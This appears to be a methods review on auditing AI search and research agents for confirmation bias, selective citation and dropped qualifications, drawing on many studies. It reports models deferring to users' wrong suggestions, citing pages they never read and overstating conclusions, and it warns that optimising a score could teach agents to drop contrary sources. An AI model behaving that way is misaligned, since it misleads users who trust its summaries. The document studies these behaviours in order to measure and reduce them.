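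When the sources change with the suggested answer, the search engine could plausibly be the cause rather than the model. *FVA-RAG* (2025) argues that engines which match passages to a question by meaning tend to return passages that confirm the question's premise. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested this with 2,728 questions rewritten to contain a misconception. A standard reranker, which re-sorts search results, needed ten passages to supply the correcting evidence as often as the paper's method did with five. Even neutral questions may produce biased results. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) describes how a retrieval model could favour a passage that contains the familiar answer over one that addresses the question but gives a different answer.

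### The paired-question design

The auditor asks one question in three ways:

- **Neutral:** "Does this supplement shorten colds?"
- **Leaning for:** the same question, then "I believe it does, but I'm not sure. Can you check?"
- **Leaning against:** the same question, then "I believe it doesn't, but I'm not sure. Can you check?"

The question never changes, and the two suggestions differ by one word. Asking "Why does this supplement work?" would be a worse test because it calls for a one-sided answer, as many of DeepTRACE's debate questions do. The two suggestions also need the same grammatical form. *SWAY* (2026), which measures how far models defer to users, cites experiments in which models deferred more to statements than to questions, and more when the user wrote in the first person.

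A model that tends to say yes could appear to be agreeing with the user. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by reversing both the opinion and the question. Some prompts state a belief that abortion is totally justified, and others that it is totally unjustified. Each belief is followed in some prompts by a question about whether abortion is justified, and in others by one about whether it is unjustified. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it exactly half the time. The six models tested leaned towards the user's opinion, even on factual subjects such as physics. The models had no search tools, so the study doesn't show whether their sources would also have changed.

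Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model version, the search tool and the user's location. Each run should start in a new conversation. The engine matters most, since *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) put the same prompts to different AI search products and found that 85% of the comparisons had no cited page in common. It also helps to rotate the three wordings throughout the day, so that a change in the search index affects them all.

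The main result is the share of cited sources that oppose the claim. The claim stays the same for all three wordings, so a source's label doesn't depend on what the user suggested. Here are some invented results for a pool in which half the sources oppose the claim that the supplement works:

| Neutral | Leaning for | Leaning against | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 80% | The sources follow the suggestion in both directions |
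| 50% | 20% | 50% | The sources follow only a favourable suggestion |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The sources are one-sided, but the suggestion isn't the cause |
| 20% | 5% | 35% | The suggestion adds to a skew that was already there |

In the third row, the cause could be the search engine, the wording of the neutral question or the model's own leaning, so the auditor needs a further test.

### How much sources vary anyway

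A model can cite very different sources when asked the same question twice. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of sources that both answers cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If two answers each cite four trials and share two, the overlap is 2 out of 6, or 0.33.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) repeated identical queries and found an overlap in cited websites of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The overlap can be far lower for exact pages. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran one prompt ten times, and the typical pair of reports had an overlap of just over 0.01. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) asked a scholarly assistant the same questions twice, and between 34% and 95% of the first answer's references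 reappeared in the second, depending on the question.

Some of this variation comes from the queries the models write. In *Ask Again* (2026), ChatGPT kept to a single search query in only 2 of 400 sets of repeated runs, while Perplexity did so in 298.

An auditor who skips the repeated runs can easily mistake this noise for an effect. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave the agent Qwen3.5 a wrong hint and compared the first 50 pages it retrieved with those from a run without the hint. Of the pages that appeared in either run, 63.87% appeared in only one. The figure for two runs without any hint was almost the same, at 63.77%.

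The auditor should compare the average source overlap between runs of the same prompt with the average overlap between runs whose prompts suggest opposite answers. If the suggestion changes the sources, the second average will be lower. When runs of the same prompt overlap by only 0.01, this comparison is useless because the overlap has almost no room to fall. The auditor can still compare the share of contrary sources, because that share can be the same even when two answers cite entirely different pages.

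The number of runs limits what one question can show. With three runs leaning for and three against, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation would happen by chance 5% of the time. With five runs of each, there are 252 ways, and the chance falls to 0.4%. To make a claim about the system in general, the auditor needs many questions and can apply Gøtzsche's sign test to them. If the difference is in the suggested direction on 15 of 20 questions, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance is about 2%.

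*Don't Measure Once* (2026) compares only runs made within 24 hours of each other and drops answers that cite nothing, which removed about a quarter of its runs. An audit should also report how often each wording led to an answer without citations, because a suggestion might stop the model from searching.

Labelling is the main cost, since every run can bring in new sources. The labeller shouldn't know which wording produced them.

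### Planting a wrong hypothesis

The most detailed experiment of this kind replaces the web with small invented worlds, so that the researchers know the right answer and the position of every document. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 200 such worlds to test planted hypotheses and ran ten models in them. In one world, the question is who wrote the fictional "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three firsthand records from the time name the correct author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later documents name Maren Corvane, and the rest are irrelevant. All the names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory.

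The agent could run keyword searches, each returning up to three short previews, and open documents in full. It had eight actions in total. In one condition, the user only asked the question. In another, the user also said they thought the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The researchers compared accuracy, how often the agent retrieved at least one document supporting the correct answer (the counter-evidence), and how often it opened one.

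The first three columns of figures below show how the wrong suggestion changed each of these, in percentage points. The last column shows how accuracy changed when the researchers kept the wrong suggestion but told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Accuracy after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
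| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +30.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | not tested |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | not tested |
| Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | not tested |

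Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The tenth model, Fable 5, is missing because it more often failed to respond in one condition than in the other.

The other six models failed in three ways. Luna and Sol retrieved counter-evidence less often when given a suggested answer. Luna retrieved it in 76% of trials without a suggestion and 20.5% with one. Qwen3-Next still retrieved most of the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it nearly as often as they did without a suggestion but gave more wrong answers. In trials where MiniMax opened counter-evidence, it gave the wrong name 23% of the time without a suggestion and 45% with one.

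Luna's queries explain much of its loss. When the question suggested the wrong answer, 79% of them contained the suggested name, compared with 14% when it didn't. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" returns documents about Maren Corvane, and three of those fill a page of results. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or copying a name from the question. Real search engines return longer lists, so copying a name might do less damage there. An auditor can check the effect of including the name by rerunning the agent's queries without it.

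The instruction to look for opposing evidence brought Sol almost back to normal. It also raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, although GLM-5 opened opposing evidence only slightly more often. MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate. A second instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, helped Luna, Sol and GLM-5 by smaller amounts, did almost nothing for Qwen3-Next and lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 12.5 points. These tests were exploratory, but they are a good reason to try such an instruction on a given model before relying on it. They also show that counting how many opposing sources a model opens is a poor way to judge whether a fix has worked.

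A correct suggestion from the user improved accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so some deference is reasonable. The experiment can't separate reasonable trust in the user from flattery or from a preference for confirming evidence. It also measured final answers instead of citations, and its documents had a median length of 17 or 18 words. The three patterns are worth looking for in a real audit, but the effect sizes may not carry over to the web.

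### Keeping the documents fixed

If a suggestion changes the answer even when the documents stay the same, some of its influence must come after the search. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested this with 49 health questions for which experts had already marked documents as helpful or harmful. The user either suggested the correct answer, asked neutrally or suggested the wrong answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer to the 27 general health questions:

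| Document supplied | User suggests the correct answer | Neutral | User suggests the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One harmful document | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

The user's wording affected accuracy, but a single harmful document affected it more. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 was usually right whatever the user suggested. There were exceptions to the effect of wording, although Amirshahi and colleagues describe it as consistent across models. For example, on questions about COVID-19 with a helpful document, GPT-5 was right 86.0% of the time when the user suggested the correct answer and 95.8% when the user suggested the wrong one.

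The researchers' prompts also differed in more than the suggested answer. One version credited the claim to the user's doctor and asked how the treatment works, while the other expressed disbelief and ended with "Right?". The researchers swapped these templates depending on whether the treatment worked, which evens out some of the difference. The difference would be a bigger problem in an audit of sources, because asking a model to explain how a treatment works also asks it for favourable pages.

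The sources can also determine the conclusion. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) measures this by changing the sources and keeping the question fixed. An agent reads either five documents that favour office work or a mirrored set of five that favour remote work, then makes six decisions about a company's policy. The difference between the two sets of decisions shows how far the agent follows one-sided evidence.

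This short test predicted how the same agents would respond to 45 other documents. Across three model families not used to design the test, the rankings from the test and from the documents had a correlation of 0.855. The test flagged nine combinations of model and decision as susceptible, all correctly, but missed four others. A warning that the selection might over-represent one side didn't reliably help. Three agents based on GPT-5.6 showed no statistically significant response to the 45 documents on any single decision.

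The documents were synthetic and all about remote work, so the method needs testing on other subjects. An auditor can use it as an easy first step to check whether a one-sided search is likely to produce a one-sided conclusion in a particular system.

### Order and presentation

The position of a document in the search results can also influence an agent. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one neutral, and swapped the positions of the supporting and misleading documents. Agents could take only three actions. Putting the misleading document first led nine of the ten models to give the wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 points for MiniMax. Missing responses left the result for Fable 5 uncertain.

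The order hardly mattered when the researchers removed the search and put all the evidence in the prompt. Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect, of 7.5 points. Other studies that put the documents in the prompt had similar results. Usman found that changing the mix of posts shifted a small Llama model's decisions, while rearranging the same posts made no clear difference. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether the helpful document came first or second.

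The likely reason is that order affects which documents an agent opens. When Opus 5 saw the misleading document first, it gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it also opened the correct document, and in 43% of the trials where it didn't.

Earlier searches in the same conversation can have a similar effect. Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten unproductive searches before the agent began. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. An auditor who asks all three versions of a question in one conversation would therefore be testing the effect of earlier searches as well as that of the suggested answer.

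The best evidence on whether order affects citations comes from *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), in which a GPT-5.4 agent searched the web to answer 129 everyday questions. The agent cited documents ranked first 85.1% of the time and those ranked fifth 42.8% of the time. This gap could mean that a higher position makes a document more likely to be cited, or that better documents rank higher.

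To separate the effect of order from differences between the documents, Selvam and Ghosh found 113 pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact. They swapped the order of each pair, kept the rest of the search record fixed, and had the model write its answer again. Moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, but had no effect in a second set of tests. Most of the original gap in citation rates therefore probably came from differences between the documents. An auditor who compared only citation rates by position would have greatly overestimated the effect of order.

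They also rewrote one document in each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer, while the total number of citations stayed about the same. It was unclear whether the structure made the document more likely to be cited at all. So if a model is given favourable trials as tidy summaries and contrary ones as dense papers, it could cite the favourable ones more because of their layout rather than their findings. But the documents in each pair agreed, so the study doesn't show how much layout matters when sources conflict.

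When the researchers regenerated some answers without changing anything, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document flipped. Their method also needs repeated runs, but it is useful for auditing suggested answers. An auditor can freeze the record of a neutral search, add the user's suggestion and regenerate only the answer. If the citations change more than they do between identical replays, the suggestion is affecting the writing. A full rerun with the suggestion then shows how much more the citations change when the suggestion can also affect the search.

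### The user's opinion and the model's own leaning

The paired questions test deference to the user. They don't show whether a model favours sources that agree with the answer it would have given anyway, which could happen even when the question is neutral. Testing for that takes four steps:

1. Ask the neutral question about 20 times without search, each time in a new conversation, and record the answers. If 18 of the 20 are yes, the model leans strongly towards yes.
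2. Ask the same neutral question with search, again in new conversations and without mentioning the recorded answers.
3. Label the cited sources without looking at the recorded answers.
4. Compare how often the model cites sources on each side of the pool, as in the odds-ratio test, with the recorded answer in place of the final one.

A model's leaning has to be recorded before it sees any documents, because documents can hide it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) gave two models text containing wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly on their own. The models were allowed to use their own knowledge, but they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time.

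A match between a model's recorded answer and its sources isn't enough to show selective quotation. Models learn from much of the same literature that they later search, so a model may lean towards yes because the better studies support that answer. One solution is to give two models the same search tool and choose questions on which their recorded answers differ. If the model that leans towards yes cites more favourable sources than the other, the literature can't be the reason, because it is the same for both. Some of the questions should have the two leanings reversed, to rule out the possibility that one model cites more positive findings whatever its answer.

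Several experiments cover parts of this test. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models wrong answers from an outside source. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65.4% of those that matched its own most common wrong answer and 6.4% of comparable ones that didn't. Every model tested showed the effect, though it was much smaller in some. A model with a strong leaning might accept a trial that supports it just as readily, although the study didn't involve choosing sources.

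Pagadala and colleagues tested a setting closer to search. They recorded a wrong answer that each model had given without search, then placed it in a conversation as either the model's own earlier statement or the user's claim. Nemotron answered correctly 73.2% of the time when the supplied documents contained the correct answer. That fell to 57.2% when its earlier answer appeared as a confident statement of its own, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on that answer. Accuracy barely changed for two of the other three models when the user insisted. For the third, gpt-oss, it fell by 12.6 points, more often because the model declined to answer than because it agreed with the user.

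The insistent user also used stronger words, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who was speaking. In a test with search that kept the wording identical, attributing the claim to the user raised agreement by 7 points for Qwen3.5 and lowered it by 7 points for Nemotron.

The results without a hint are more relevant to the model's own leaning. After searching, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron returned to the recorded wrong answer in 2% and 3% of cases, compared with 10% and 21% when someone had stated it in the conversation. For a few questions, the recorded answer was a substitute from another question. An unstated guess therefore seems to have had little effect on the answer after searching. But these were obscure questions on which the models were probably guessing, and a model may be more likely to keep an answer that it gives every time.

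Citations can also hide a model's reliance on memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced a fact in every supplied passage, so any answer containing the original fact had to come from memory. In the four larger models (3 to 14 billion parameters), 89% to 100% of the claims that repeated the original fact still cited a passage, even though the passages now stated something else. The auditor should therefore check that each cited source supports its sentence before counting that source as agreeing with the model's leaning.

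Reducing a model's deference to users may also make it less responsive to evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), removing a small set of internal weights that made models agree with users reduced that agreement, but it also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A developer who trains a model to resist suggestions should check that it still changes its answer when given good contrary evidence.

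### Politically contested questions

Political questions are an obvious way to test for a model's own leaning. *MillStone* (2025) summarises several studies that gave models political quizzes and found a broadly centre-left position by American standards. Its own experiments test how arguments in the prompt affect a model's position. Neither the quizzes nor these experiments examine which sources the model would choose.

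Two studies of political citations, by contrast, examine the sources that models cite but don't compare them with positions the models had taken before searching. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scored the reliability and political leaning of websites that GPT models cited. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) varied the user's ideology and political knowledge, and found that answers about ruling parties cited a smaller share of primary sources than answers about opposition parties.

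Pagadala and colleagues mention a benchmark, CoBiT, that comes closer to a full test. It uses paired scientific claims to measure confirmation bias when a model ranks sources and when it writes. A full test on political questions does not seem to exist yet. It would need factual claims with evidence on both sides, such as whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. It would also need labels for the position each article's evidence supports, because website scores would be a poor substitute. A conservative newspaper may report a study that found no job losses, and counting that article as conservative evidence would put it on the wrong side.

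## Checking what was left out of a quoted source

The tests so far mostly compare the sources an answer cites with the ones it doesn't. Selective excerpting happens within a single source, when an answer uses a passage but leaves out the text that qualifies it.

A five-sentence letter to a medical journal in 1980 is a notorious example. Becker's Hospital Review's *How a 101-word letter in an academic journal* quotes its conclusion that, although hospitals used narcotics widely, "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction". According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, other publications had cited the letter 608 times by March 2017. Of these, 72% used it as evidence that treating pain with opioids rarely led to addiction, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. An author who quoted only "the development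 of addiction is rare" would have copied the words exactly but omitted the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim to medical patients with no history of addiction.

### How often human authors misrepresent a source

Researchers have been checking medical journals for quotation errors since 1985. A quotation error is a statement that misrepresents the source it cites, even if the statement is a paraphrase. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers don't count.

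*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 of these studies. A major error is a statement that the source does not support at all. For example, one paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error is an inaccuracy that does not affect the main point, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The combined rates were 11.9% for major errors, 11.5% for minor errors and 25.4% for all errors.

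The update, Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It reports a total error rate of 16.9%, with 8.0% major and 7.8% minor errors. The rate is lower because the update counts errors per quotation instead of per reference, and an article often quotes the same reference more than once. Recalculating the original 28 studies per quotation gives 17.0%, and the error rate shows no trend over time, so the lower figure doesn't show that authors have become more careful. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* also counted errors per quotation and found a rate of 14.5%.

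These totals are an imperfect baseline for selective excerpting. Many of the studies count citing a review instead of the original research as an error, although this is unrelated to dropped qualifications. Baethge and Jergas also state that they did not examine selectivity. A dropped qualification could count as a major error, a minor error or no error, depending on the study. Raters agree fairly well overall, with an average kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But in the one study that reported agreement on minor errors separately, kappa was only 0.26.

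Research on citations in psychology comes closer, because it counts missing qualifications separately. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* compared 3,347 statements from eight leading journals with the findings they cited. *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) summarises a similar check of briefs the American Psychological Association submitted to courts. Bioethics Today's *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)* used a broader middle category, "partially accurate", for 154 citations in a US government report.

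| Texts checked | Source misrepresented | Qualification missing or only partly accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Psychological Association court briefs | 7% | 20% |
| Make America Healthy Again report | 20.1% | 31.2% |

The court briefs and the government report, both written to inform decisions, had higher rates in the last column than the journals. Three sets of texts are too few to show that purpose explains the difference, but an auditor should probably not assume that 9% is normal for writing that argues a case.

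Language models may overgeneralise more often than people when summarising research. Singha Roy and colleagues cite an earlier test of ten models on about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overgeneralisations.

### Checking an excerpt

An auditor can check one quotation or paraphrase as follows.

1. Find the passage in the source. Software can search for an exact quotation, but a paraphrase takes more reading because it may draw on several passages.
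2. Read the full sentence, the paragraph around it and any table it refers to.
3. Go through the whole source and list everything that limits or contradicts the passage. This includes limits on who the result applies to, doubts about how reliable it is, and results that point the other way.
4. Cross off anything that the answer mentions elsewhere. A limit in the answer's next sentence isn't missing.
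5. Put each remaining item back into the answer and ask whether it would change what the reader concludes or does.

Ideally, the person who draws up the list has not seen the answer, for the same reason that people who label sources should not see it. If the source reports many separate outcomes, the outcome matrix is a better way to record them than a list.

Reading the whole source takes the most time, but an abstract can state a result more strongly than the discussion does. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion was the most cautious in six of eight journals, while the sections were similar in the humanities and social science journals. All the journals came from one publisher and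 nobody checked the model's ratings, but the result is a good reason to read the discussion. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as common.

Some sources have no abstract. *Case study in major quotation errors* examined how systematic reviews cited a commentary that criticised a popular tool for rating study quality. Of 96 reviews that cited the commentary, 94 presented it as supporting the tool. Most of the reviews' authors had apparently not read the commentary.

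The final step depends on judgement, and small changes in wording can matter. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants thought unhedged, present-tense scientific conclusions applied more broadly than hedged or past-tense ones. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" can therefore make a finding seem broader without leaving out any facts.

#### A drug that helps only some patients

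Suppose a trial of a new migraine drug includes 600 people, a quarter of whom have aura (visual or other disturbances that come with the headache). A chatbot tells a user that, in a trial of 600 people, the drug "reduced migraine days by 2.1 a month". Those words are in the paper, but the full sentence begins "Among patients with aura".

The auditor reads the paper and makes this list:

| What the paper also reports | Where | Would restoring it change the reader's conclusion? |
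|---|---|---|
| The 2.1 days applies only to patients with aura | Same sentence | Yes, because most people with migraine in the trial did not have aura |
| Patients without aura had no benefit (0.0 days, 95% interval −0.7 to 0.7) | Results table | Yes, but it largely repeats the correction above |
| For all 600 patients, the reduction was 0.5 days (−0.1 to 1.1) | Results table | Yes, because the trial as a whole did not clearly show a benefit |
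| The researchers decided to compare patients with and without aura after seeing the data | Discussion | Yes, because the benefit for patients with aura is now less certain too |
| 12% of patients on the drug stopped because of nausea, against 2% on placebo | Results | Yes for someone deciding whether to take it |
| All the patients were under 65 | Methods | Only for older readers |
| The trial took place in one country | Discussion | Probably not |

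This quotation would pass a check for exact wording and might pass a check of citation support, but the user would expect a benefit that three-quarters of the patients did not get.

The most important correction fits in one sentence: "The drug reduced migraine days by 2.1 a month in patients with aura, but had no clear effect in the rest." A longer answer should add that the researchers chose this comparison afterwards. That would be just as important if the user had mentioned having aura, although leaving out the subgroup would then matter much less.

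One misleading excerpt may be an accident. The auditor can check whether an answer drops qualifications selectively by comparing how many it keeps from sources on each side. Suppose it keeps 4 of 20 important qualifications from sources that support its conclusion and 9 of 12 from sources that oppose it. As with missing sources, lack of space can't explain that difference.

#### Caveats that don't belong

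An auditor should not reward answers merely for containing more caveats. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) took 144 passages that models had rewritten and removed only the ungrounded qualifications. AI reviewers then scored the passages 0.82 points lower on average on a 1-to-10 scale, and 1.12 points lower for soundness. A developer who trained a model to please such reviewers could get answers full of empty warnings that still leave out the aura. The procedure above avoids this because only a specific limit found in the source can count as missing.

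#### Automating the check

Software is much better at finding a passage than at deciding whether an answer represents it fairly. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge whether a source supports a statement, contradicts it or gives too little information. They averaged the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, over the three labels. The best model scored 87% on short claims that each made a single point, but no model scored above 53% on 222 real citations from journal articles.

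The result for qualifications is worse than that average suggests. Huang and colleagues grouped partly supported citations with contradicted ones, so most dropped qualifications would fall in that group, where no model scored above 30%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better. But a high score on tidy test claims is weak evidence that a checker works on real citations.

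### How SmoothScore works

Checking excerpts one at a time can miss an overstatement that appears only when a report combines its sources. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. The report's conclusion is partly supported, but it is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. Their method, SmoothScore, measures smoothing in five steps.

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It has to include any hedges, limits and contrasting statements nearby. Otherwise the checker would itself be quoting selectively, and would blame the report for qualifications that the report had included.
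2. **Collect evidence for and against.** For each conclusion, two model readers go through the full text of every cited document. A supporting reader collects findings that back the conclusion, and a sceptical reader collects findings that contradict or limit it. Both copy the exact passage and rate its strength. The sceptical reader also notes when a finding only confirms a limit that the conclusion already admits.
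3. **Identify the aspects.** A model lists the different issues that bear on the conclusion, then merges duplicates across documents. For the migraine drug, these might be who benefits, how large the benefit is and what side effects occur.
4. **Group the evidence by aspect.** Findings on the same issue go together, whichever side they support. A finding about nausea then doesn't get weighed against one about migraine days.
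5. **Score the conclusion.** A model judge reads the grouped evidence and works out the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to it.

The judge weighs how relevant and direct the evidence is, and has instructions not to count passages. Ten restatements of one finding are still one finding. The required change determines the score from 1 to 5. Here is how invented conclusions about the migraine drug might score, leaving aside the late choice of comparison:

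| Score | Change needed | Conclusion in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The drug helped patients with aura but not others, and nausea made some stop |
| 2 | Add a caveat | The drug helped patients with aura but not others |
| 3 | Revise an important part | The drug reduces migraine days |
| 4 | Rebalance the whole conclusion | The drug works whether or not patients have aura |
| 5 | Replace it | The drug works best in patients without aura |

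Another judge might reasonably give "The drug reduces migraine days" a 4, because most patients in the trial did not benefit. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on how much of the original conclusion still holds after the correction.

### Smoothing in current research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four sets of research questions. QUEST and DR Tulu are openly available research agents, and the others are commercial. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the four sets.

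| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even in the best result, more than a fifth of conclusions scored 3 or above. In a typical failure, Gemini wrote in a report on fake GPS signals in self-driving cars that combining satellite positioning with other sensors ensures that a fake signal "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". The cited documents showed that the combination often detects such attacks but sometimes fails, and the judge gave the conclusion a 4.

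Gemini also cited the most documents, typically two to five times as many as Luna or Sol, which gave it more findings to reconcile. But among reports by the same system, those that cited more documents were hardly any more smoothed, so the number of sources doesn't explain much by itself.

A more likely contributor is that agents often cite pages they haven't read. On the largest question set, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and 45 of its 65 reports cited no page it had opened. For the pages it didn't open, it relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited, although its search tool may have supplied more of each page than outsiders can see. Gemini's interface doesn't show which pages it opened.

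Opening a page isn't always enough, either. QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited on the same questions and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. A separate model read each page and gave QUEST only the extracts related to what QUEST was searching for. If that was evidence of a benefit, the extracts could easily have left out the limits.

To test whether reading helps, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and had them write new reports. Some versions also included instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language that the sources didn't justify. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

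| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions to be careful work best when the model has the text that contains the qualifications. Together, the two changes removed more than half of the smoothing but made the reports 30% to 40% longer.

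### How far people agree with the scores

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. The judge, GPT-5, gave the same score as the first author 56% of the time and came within one point 93% of the time. The two authors agreed exactly 58% of the time and within one point 96% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, since most scores fall between 1 and 3.

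The cutoff at 3 is less secure. Of the conclusions that the judge scored 3 or more, the first author gave only 62% a score that high. The judge also exaggerated the differences between systems:

| System | Average score from the first author | Average score from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 1.96 | 1.71 |
| DR Tulu | 2.16 | 2.60 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.71 | 3.04 |

The gap between Luna and Gemini was 0.75 points for the human scorer and 1.33 for the judge. The ranking seems fairly reliable, because two other model judges ranked the systems in the same order. But Gemini's 85% to 93% is probably too high, and Luna's 23% to 32% may be too low. Having people outside the research team score a larger sample would help.

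The evidence that SmoothScore collects seems useful even where its scores are debatable. Sonnet 5's reports gained 12.0 points on a separate set of expert-written criteria when it revised them using only that evidence, and 9.7 points when it used the full documents, which were about five times as long. An auditor could use the sceptical reader's passages as a draft list of missing qualifications, then decide which ones matter.

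### Sources that the report never cited

SmoothScore uses only the documents that a report cites, and the judge has instructions to treat the supplied evidence as "the entire universe". The method therefore can't detect sources that the report left out altogether. If the supplement answer cites four favourable trials and concludes that the supplement shortens colds, those trials may contain nothing that contradicts the conclusion, and the answer could score a perfect 1.

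Citing more fairly could even worsen the score. If the answer cited all ten trials and kept the same conclusion, the judge would see five trials that found no benefit and might give it a 4. Training an agent to lower its SmoothScore might therefore teach it to drop contrary sources instead of softening its conclusions.

One remedy is to run the method twice, first on the cited documents and then on the whole candidate pool. If the supplement answer scores 1 on its own four trials and 4 on all ten, the difference comes from the trials it left out. If it scores 4 both times, it overstates even the trials it cites. Singha Roy and colleagues did not test this version, and the auditor would have to build the pool first.

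## Using language models to detect omissions

Studies of similar tasks suggest that a model judge is bad at finding omissions when it gets the answer and the sources and is asked whether anything important is missing. It does better when it gets a list of specific items and has to look for each one, although it still misses most omissions.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

Omissions are harder for a judge to detect than false statements because they leave no text to compare with the source. The surrounding text only occasionally makes an omission easy to spot. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* describes one such case, a German newspaper's report on a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents found ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% found them left-leaning. These figures leave more than a quarter of respondents unaccounted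 for, including the 19% who thought the programmes leaned right.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfect reviewer can miss omissions. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether a given item belongs on a list. It can find every wrong item by testing those already there, but it has to think of a missing item before it can test it. It can't be sure the list is complete unless it tests every possible candidate or knows how many items there should be. A model that checks for omissions therefore needs the pool of candidates as well as the answer.

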